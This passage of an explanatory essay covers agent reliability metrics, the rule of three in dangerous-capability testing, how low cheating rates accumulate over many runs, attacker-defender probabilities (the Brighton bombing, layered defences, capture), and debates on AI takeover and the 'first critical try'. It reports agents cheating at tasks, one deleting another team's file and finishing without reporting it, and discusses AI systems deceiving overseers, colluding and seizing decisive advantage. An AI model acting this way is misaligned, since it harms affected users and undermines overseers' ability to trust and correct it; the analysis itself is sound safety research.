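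The last column shows the share of tasks with 20 successes. Li and colleagues give a higher pass^20 for Kimi-K3, 17.6%, because they use the (c/m)^k estimate, which counts a task with 19 successes and one failure as 36% of a reliable one.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the test rather than the agents. Another language model plays the customer, and it words its replies differently each time. When Li and colleagues had two other models check a large sample of these replies, the models marked 6.3% as inventing or contradicting important facts. Human reviewers examined some of the marked replies and agreed with the models on only about half. The benchmark also counts technical errors as failures, so some of the failed runs would probably have passed otherwise.

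### Which measure fits which purpose

pass@k suits tasks where somebody can recognise a success and a failure costs little. A good example is a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check step by step. If the checker accepts the proof, it makes no difference how many attempts failed before it. A system that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof in about 300 attempts. But the proof doesn't show how often the system succeeds. A system with a 90% success rate could have produced the same one.

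Brooker (2026), a software engineer, calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving", because a fairly small k can make almost any agent look good. Brooker accepts the measure for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no person involved. The evaluator has to be very reliable if successes are rare. If an agent is right in 1% of its attempts, and the evaluator accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

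Business tasks are often harder to check. In an analysis of nearly 80,000 failed Thinkingbox runs, 81% ended normally after the agent used a tool that changes records. Someone who checked only whether the agent had acted and finished would have counted them as successes. The benchmark can identify these failures because its designers know what the records should look like, but an employer usually doesn't. Retrying can also be harmful outside a test. Of the failures, 43% included an extra, unwanted change, and a company can't reset its records before each attempt as the benchmark does.

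Repeated success therefore matters more when each run has consequences. Princeton HAL, a university project that evaluates agents, distinguishes agents that assist people from those that replace them. A coding assistant may need only moderate reliability because a programmer reviews its work. But for an agent that handles customer service or manages a database without such review, Princeton HAL considers a 90% success rate unacceptable if the failures are unpredictable.

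But pass^k is not always the right measure for such work. If each failure does separate harm, the operator mainly needs to know the average number of failures, which depends on the success rate for single runs. Schmid suggests using pass^k to plan how many staff an airline needs for requests that the agent can't handle. With a 70% success rate, 1,000 requests lead to 300 failures on average, and calculating this doesn't require the pass^3 of 34%.

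pass^k is more useful when one failure spoils a whole series, or when an operator wants to know which tasks to hand over. A company could give GPT-6 Astra the kinds of task it completed every time and leave the ones it never completed to people. With Kimi-K3, it would know much less about which runs to check. Even 20 successes in a row don't prove that an agent is reliable, however, since an agent that fails 14% of the time would achieve them about once in twenty tries.

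### Tests for a dangerous ability

Safety testers often want to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, such as break into a well-protected computer network. One genuine success shows that it can, however many attempts it took. Failures are less conclusive, because the model might have succeeded on the next attempt.

The *rule of three* gives a limit on the success rate after n failures and no successes. Suppose the attempts are independent and the model succeeds in each with probability p. It fails all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate compatible with the failures, at the 95% level, is the one at which this probability is still 5%:

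(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 failures in a row, the success rate could still be about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 failures in a row.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the testers switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results show what the models are able to do rather than what the public can get them to do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a technical problem stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6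 Sol failed every test.

The first success of either Astra model was enough to show that it had the ability, and the later ones showed that it could use the ability consistently. If GPT-5.6 Sol also took 12 tests, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. (The rule of three gives 25%, because the approximation is less accurate for so few attempts.)

An average success rate can also hide how many different tasks a model can complete. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model averaged a 59% success rate across ten long attack scenarios but succeeded at least once in nine of them. The second figure is more important for someone who wants to know which attacks are possible.

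The rule of three also helps to assess claims that a model has gained a new ability. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model by rewarding correct answers, then gave the original and trained versions 64 attempts at each question. On 100 questions that required two linked searches, the original answered 77 correctly at least once and the trained version 81. The trained version answered five that the original never did, but failed every attempt at one that the original had answered.

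Zhai and colleagues conclude that training gave the model abilities it had lacked. But the original may have been able to answer those five questions occasionally, since 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%. If each of the six differences were equally likely to favour either version, at least five would favour the trained one 11% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems, where the search training shouldn't have mattered, each version solved three that the other didn't.

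The limit of 3/n applies only to attempts made in the same way. A better prompt, better tools or more time may raise the success rate, and so can a person deliberately looking for a method that works.

### How a low rate of misconduct adds up

An operator may want above all to avoid even one case of misconduct, so a low rate still matters if the agent runs often enough. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

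GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%. If every run carries the same independent risk, its chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.992^100, or 55%. In 1,000 runs, it is almost certain to cheat at least once. Gemini 4 Neon, with a rate of 8.0%, has a 57% chance of cheating at least once in ten runs.

Real cheating rates probably vary by task, because only some tasks offer an easy way to cheat. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, GPT-6.2 Astra made 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% means that it cheated in one of them. It might then cheat about 20% of the time in that scenario and never in the other 24.

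In that case, a company whose 100 runs all resemble the risky scenario will almost certainly see cheating, and a company that never uses the agent for such work will see none. A company that spreads its runs evenly over all 25 scenarios will have four risky runs and a 59% chance of at least one case of cheating. All three companies would see the same 0.8% in the tracker.

One case in 125 runs is also too little data to estimate the average rate accurately. Even if the rate were uniform, this result would be compatible with rates from about 0.02% to 4.4%, so the chance of at least one case in 100 runs could be as low as 2% or as high as 99%.

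Other tests have found much higher rates with different models and tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on AISI's cyber tests, in which models searched for hidden information under strict rules. In 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%. AISI used another language model to detect the cheating and describes these figures as lower limits because the monitor may have missed some cases. If a test detected only half of all cheating, an agent that cheated in 1.6% of runs would have a reported rate of 0.8%. That agent would have an 80% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs.

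Runs may also fail together. If thousands of companies use the same model and a software update gives it a new way to cheat, many of its copies may start cheating on the same day. The average number of cases per run might still be low over a year, but the operators would have to deal with most of them at once.

An operator who wants a 95% chance of no cheating in 100 independent runs needs an agent that cheats in at most 0.051% of runs, or about one in 1,950. By the rule of three, establishing such a rate would take more than 5,800 test runs without a single case of cheating, and those runs would need the same mix of tasks that the agent will face in use.

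## When an attacker needs one success and a defender needs them all

An operator who can't accept a single case of misconduct needs every run to go well. Anyone facing a persistent attacker has the same problem. On 12 October 1984, a bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was staying for her party's conference. It had been planted by the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Five people died, but Thatcher escaped. Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, reports the Home Secretary's statement that the attack was meant to kill most of the Cabinet.

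The IRA admitted that it had been unlucky, but told Thatcher that "we only have to be lucky once" and "you will have to be lucky always". Mac Eoin quotes more of the statement in *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, an article in a republican newspaper. The IRA was claiming that one success would be enough for it, so the British government had to prevent every attack.

### Four premises

The threat contains an argument that the attacker will eventually win. It needs four premises:

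1. The attempts continue.
2. Each attempt has some chance of success.
3. A failure costs the attacker little.
4. One success is final.

The first premise was false in the IRA's case. The IRA fired mortars at Downing Street in 1991, when John Major was prime minister, but killed nobody. It stopped its campaign in 1997 without having killed a prime minister. Thatcher left office in 1990 and lived until 2013. A defender can win by surviving until the attacker gives up, which may not take extraordinary luck. If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and the attacker stops after five, the defender has a 77% chance of surviving them all.

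The second premise is too weak, because the chance of success may shrink as the defender learns. If it starts at 5% and halves after every failure, the attacker's total chance is only 9.7%, even with unlimited attempts. If it shrinks more slowly, to 5% divided by n on the nth attempt, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. But the attacker would need more than half a million attempts for a 50% chance of success, which may be too many to be practical.

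The third premise was only partly true. According to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, the bomber hid the device in room 629 with a long time fuse, 24 days before it exploded. Police caught him and he went to prison. The IRA lost one man and could send others, so the failure harmed the bomber far more than it did the organisation.

A later splinter group, the "Real IRA", lost more when its attacks failed. The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated `Real IRA' needs to `get lucky' only once* describes a series of attacks around the start of 2001. One bomb failed to explode, soldiers defused another, and police stopped a van carrying a third and arrested four men. Security forces had many informers inside the group, which probably made its attempts fail together, because plots known to the same informer aren't independent chances to succeed.

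Whether one success is final depends on what the attacker wants. Thatcher's death would have been irreversible, but it would not have forced Britain to leave Northern Ireland. McIntyre (2024) notes that only one British prime minister has been assassinated, Spencer Perceval in 1812, and the government carried on under his successor. A thief who copies a secret file is in a much better position, because the owner can't take back what the thief has learned.

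The failed attack also had political effects. The Journal quotes Thatcher's note that talks with the Irish government would have to "go very slow", since any concession would look like a result of the bombing. She nevertheless signed the Anglo-Irish Agreement in November 1985. Counting Brighton simply as a failure leaves out these effects and the five deaths.

### Layers of defence

A defender who expects some barriers to fail can put several in the attacker's way. The security researcher Andrew Lohn modelled this in *Defense in Depth* (2019), and applied the model to large numbers of AI-driven cyberattacks in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025). Suppose that each of n layers fails with a chance of p, independently of the others. An attempt gets past all of them with a chance of p^n. If the attacker makes N independent attempts:

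chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

The formula combines the two extreme rules. The attacker must get past every layer within an attempt (the every-time rule), but only one attempt has to succeed (the once-is-enough rule). The table shows the chance of a breach if each layer fails 10% of the time.

| Layers | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
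| 4 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Each extra layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential growth in the number of attacks. This holds even for weak layers. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach by five attackers at 0.1%. By the same formula, 27 such layers would keep that chance below 0.1% against five million attackers.

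Improving each layer can lower the risk of a breach as much as adding layers. With three layers and 1,000 attempts, halving each layer's failure rate to 5% cuts the chance of a breach from 63% to 12%. This may be more practical because, as Lohn points out, every added layer can cost money, slow down work and annoy users. An extra attempt may cost an automated attacker almost nothing, so comparing the numbers alone makes the defender's position look somewhat better than it is.

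A thousand attempts, however, are often not independent. Lohn observes that copies of the same computer worm typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, because they use the same technique. The 2025 paper is about what would happen if AI made every attack different, or let attackers learn from their failures. Its formula is therefore too pessimistic for a defender who faces copies of a single attack.

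#### Layers that fail together

The 2025 paper's most important weakness is that it assumes the layers are independent. Lohn's earlier paper drops this assumption by multiplying the chance of getting through by a factor f for every layer after the first. If f is 2, a layer that normally fails 10% of the time fails 20% of the time once the attacker has passed the previous ones. The chance that an attempt gets past four layers is then 0.1 × 0.2³, or 0.08%, and the chance of a breach in 1,000 attempts rises from 9.5% to 55%. The defender would need six layers to bring that chance back below 10%.

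In that model, more layers still help. They may not if one fault opens all of them, for example because the same administrator's password controls every layer. If one attempt in 10,000 finds such a fault, the chance of a breach in 1,000 attempts is at least 9.5%, however many layers the defender adds. The Go programs that lost to the same ring attack as KataGo show that separately built defences can share a flaw.

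Attackers can resemble each other too, and Lohn finds that this helps the defender much more than similar layers help the attacker. The comparison isn't quite fair, because with four layers and 1,000 attackers, the model multiplies by the layers' factor three times and by the attackers' factor 999 times, so even a tiny similarity between attackers has an enormous effect. Similarity between attackers does help the defender, but a defender shouldn't assume that it will cancel out the similarity between layers.

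### When capture ends the contest

The main reply to the IRA's argument is that an attacker usually can't keep trying for ever. Suppose that in each round it wins with a chance of a, the defender captures it with a chance of b, and otherwise the contest goes on. Call its chance of eventually winning w. It can win in the first round, or it can survive that round without winning and be back where it started, again with a chance of w:

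w = a + (1 − a − b) × w

Moving the terms with w to one side gives (a + b) × w = a, so:

w = a / (a + b)

We can also see this by looking only at the round that ends the contest. That round brings either a win or a capture, and wins make up a/(a + b) of such rounds.

If the attacker has a 1% chance of winning and a 4% chance of capture in each round, it wins 20% of the time, even with unlimited rounds. Without the risk of capture, it would have a 63% chance of winning within 100 rounds and would be certain to win eventually. With that risk, extra rounds help little because the attacker rarely survives to use them. To do better, it must raise its chance of winning relative to its chance of capture. If it acts more cautiously and cuts both chances to a tenth of what they were, the contest takes ten times as long, but its overall chance of winning is still 20%.

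Many attacks also need several steps. A burglar has to get in, find the safe, open it and get out. If an attack has three steps, each with the same 1% chance of success and 4% chance of capture per round, and capture ends the attack, the attacker completes all three only 0.8% of the time. In such an attack, the attacker can be the one who has to succeed every time, while the defender needs to notice only once. An intruder who has a 95% chance of going unnoticed at each of twenty steps will complete them all unnoticed only 36% of the time.

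This protection is weaker if somebody replaces each captured attacker. Each attacker's whole career then counts as one attempt, and one success is again enough. Five independent attackers with a 20% chance each have a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. For the three-step attack, it would take 87 attackers to reach an even chance. Capture protects the defender best when attackers are scarce, or when catching one reveals how to stop the next.

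#### Lucky attackers in Lohn's model

Lohn's 2025 paper also models capture. Each attacker tries one layer after another, and a broken layer stays broken for that attacker until the defenders notice the attack. In the example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, and each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a layer and a 5% chance of being detected. Lohn puts the chance that at least one attacker gets through below 5%.

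The true figure in this example is about 99%. Lohn calculates an attacker's average number of failures, 19 per layer or 285 in all, and then the chance that all 285 go unnoticed. But some attackers break layers after only a few attempts, and they are the most likely to get through.

Under the win-or-capture formula, an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking the layer in each attempt and a 4.75% chance (95% × 5%) of failing and getting caught. The chance of breaking a layer before capture is therefore 5/9.75, or 51%, and the chance of breaking all 15 is about one in 22,000. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five get through on average. A defender who planned for average attackers would have stopped at 15 layers, but Lohn's broader conclusion survives the correction, since 22 layers would bring the chance that any of the 100,000 succeeds below 5%.

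### Advanced AI and the "first critical try"

Some researchers fear that an AI system much more capable than people could permanently take control from them. Preventing this is part of *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people must solve alignment on the "first critical try". He means the first time that a system operates at a level of intelligence where it would kill everyone if its goals were wrong, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.

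Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems first. He also thinks that with unlimited retries they would work out within a hundred years which ideas are sound. But he thinks they have neither the retries nor the time, because once one developer can build a dangerous system, others will be able to within about two years.

Yudkowsky's argument differs from the IRA's. The IRA expected many tries and needed one success, whereas in Yudkowsky's argument people have one try and need it to succeed. With only one attempt, needing to succeed once is the same as needing to succeed every time, and there is no repetition to turn a small risk into a large one. The table shows the difference for a defender who has a 5% chance of losing each round.

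| Contest | Chance that the defender loses |
|---|---|
| One try only | 5% |
| Twenty independent tries, and one loss is final | 64% |
| No limit on tries, but a 20% chance of capturing the attacker in each round | 20% |

Having only one try makes a failure permanent but doesn't make it likely, so Yudkowsky needs a separate argument that it is. His main one is that safe tests differ from real use. Researchers can only experiment on systems too weak to kill them. A more capable system has options the weaker ones lacked, so new problems may appear, including deliberate deception, and old ones may return. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whether to trust somebody with a billion dollars by first lending them ten dollars.

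#### Space probes and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, defends the argument with examples from engineering and war. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Engineers could correct mistakes in NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander by sending it new software. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not send a fix, and nobody could go to Mars to repair the lander.

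NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours had leaked during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth would not have reproduced those conditions exactly. Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

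These examples counter the objection that a long project offers many chances to correct mistakes. France could lose one battle and win the next, but it still had only one try at the war as a whole. The examples don't show how often one-try projects fail, because Yudkowsky chose cases that did. Viking 1 had already worked on Mars for six years when it failed. Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan succeeded. The examples are a reason to doubt that careful preparation is always enough, but we can't use them to estimate the chance of failure for AI.

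#### When is a try critical?

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is, in a sense, a critical try, because you couldn't learn from your mistake if it contained deadly poison. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, such as the moon landing, after practising in situations that are similar enough but less dangerous. Carlsmith thinks the real dispute is whether researchers can practise this way with AI.

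He defines the critical moment as the point at which AI systems gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that they could disempower all humans if they tried. Before then, people are safe even if the systems have bad goals. Afterwards, safety depends on what the systems choose to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways of reaching this point:

- One system could take over alone.
- Several systems could take over by working together.
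- Several systems could do so without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short time.
- The same could happen over a long time.

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent the first case by keeping any single system from becoming stronger than everything that could oppose it. The second is harder to avoid, because people will probably need some AI systems to restrain others, and those systems, like layers of defence, may fail together if they share a flaw. The third is harder still, since keeping the systems from communicating would not prevent it. In the fourth, people have more time to notice one system's misbehaviour and regain control before the next one acts.

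The number of critical tries could be zero if no system or group of systems ever gains such an advantage. It could also be large, because developers may follow the first dangerous system with more powerful ones, and people would then have to succeed every time. But a method that worked for the first system would probably make the next one safer, unless the new system differed in some important way.

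One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post expects a limited number of rounds, ending either in catastrophe or in a handover of the problem to AI systems that can handle it from then on. This has the same form as the win-or-capture contest. If each generation of AI brings a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 4% chance of a safe handover, catastrophe comes first 20% of the time. Delay alone wouldn't change that figure, but making a safe handover more likely relative to catastrophe would lower it. Another commenter doubts that a handover would end the danger, because the new systems would have to keep building safe successors without a mistake.

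#### Learning from earlier failures

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. But he accuses Yudkowsky of moving between two claims, that people must succeed on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything from earlier failures. Christiano expects people to learn a lot from experiments. Carlsmith adds that they might also learn from catching a system attempting to take over.

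Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never made the second claim, and his 2022 list does explicitly allow for learning from weaker systems. In their view, the question is whether people can learn enough. That seems right, and it makes the disagreement one of degree. If the first dangerous system would fail half the time without earlier experience, good experiments might reduce that to 5% or only to 45%. Those risks are very different, even though there is just one try in both cases.

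The forum user lc argues in *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* that developers can move in small steps, with safety methods that only need to carry over from one version to the next, and can correct mistakes along the way. The methods that made GPT-3 safe don't have to work on GPT-5.4. lc notes that the sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky feared has not happened so far. Commenters answer that danger can rise suddenly even if ability doesn't. Each model could be slightly more capable than the last and cause no serious harm, until one is just capable enough to succeed at something the others could not have done.

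*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but denies that Yudkowsky has shown it to be more than 98% likely. That criticism is fair, because neither the analogies nor the lack of a second try justifies such a figure. A record of safe releases can't justify much confidence in safety either. Even if every release carried the same independent risk, ten safe ones in a row would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a 26% chance of catastrophe at the next. If the earlier models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, their record is even weaker evidence about the first one that could.
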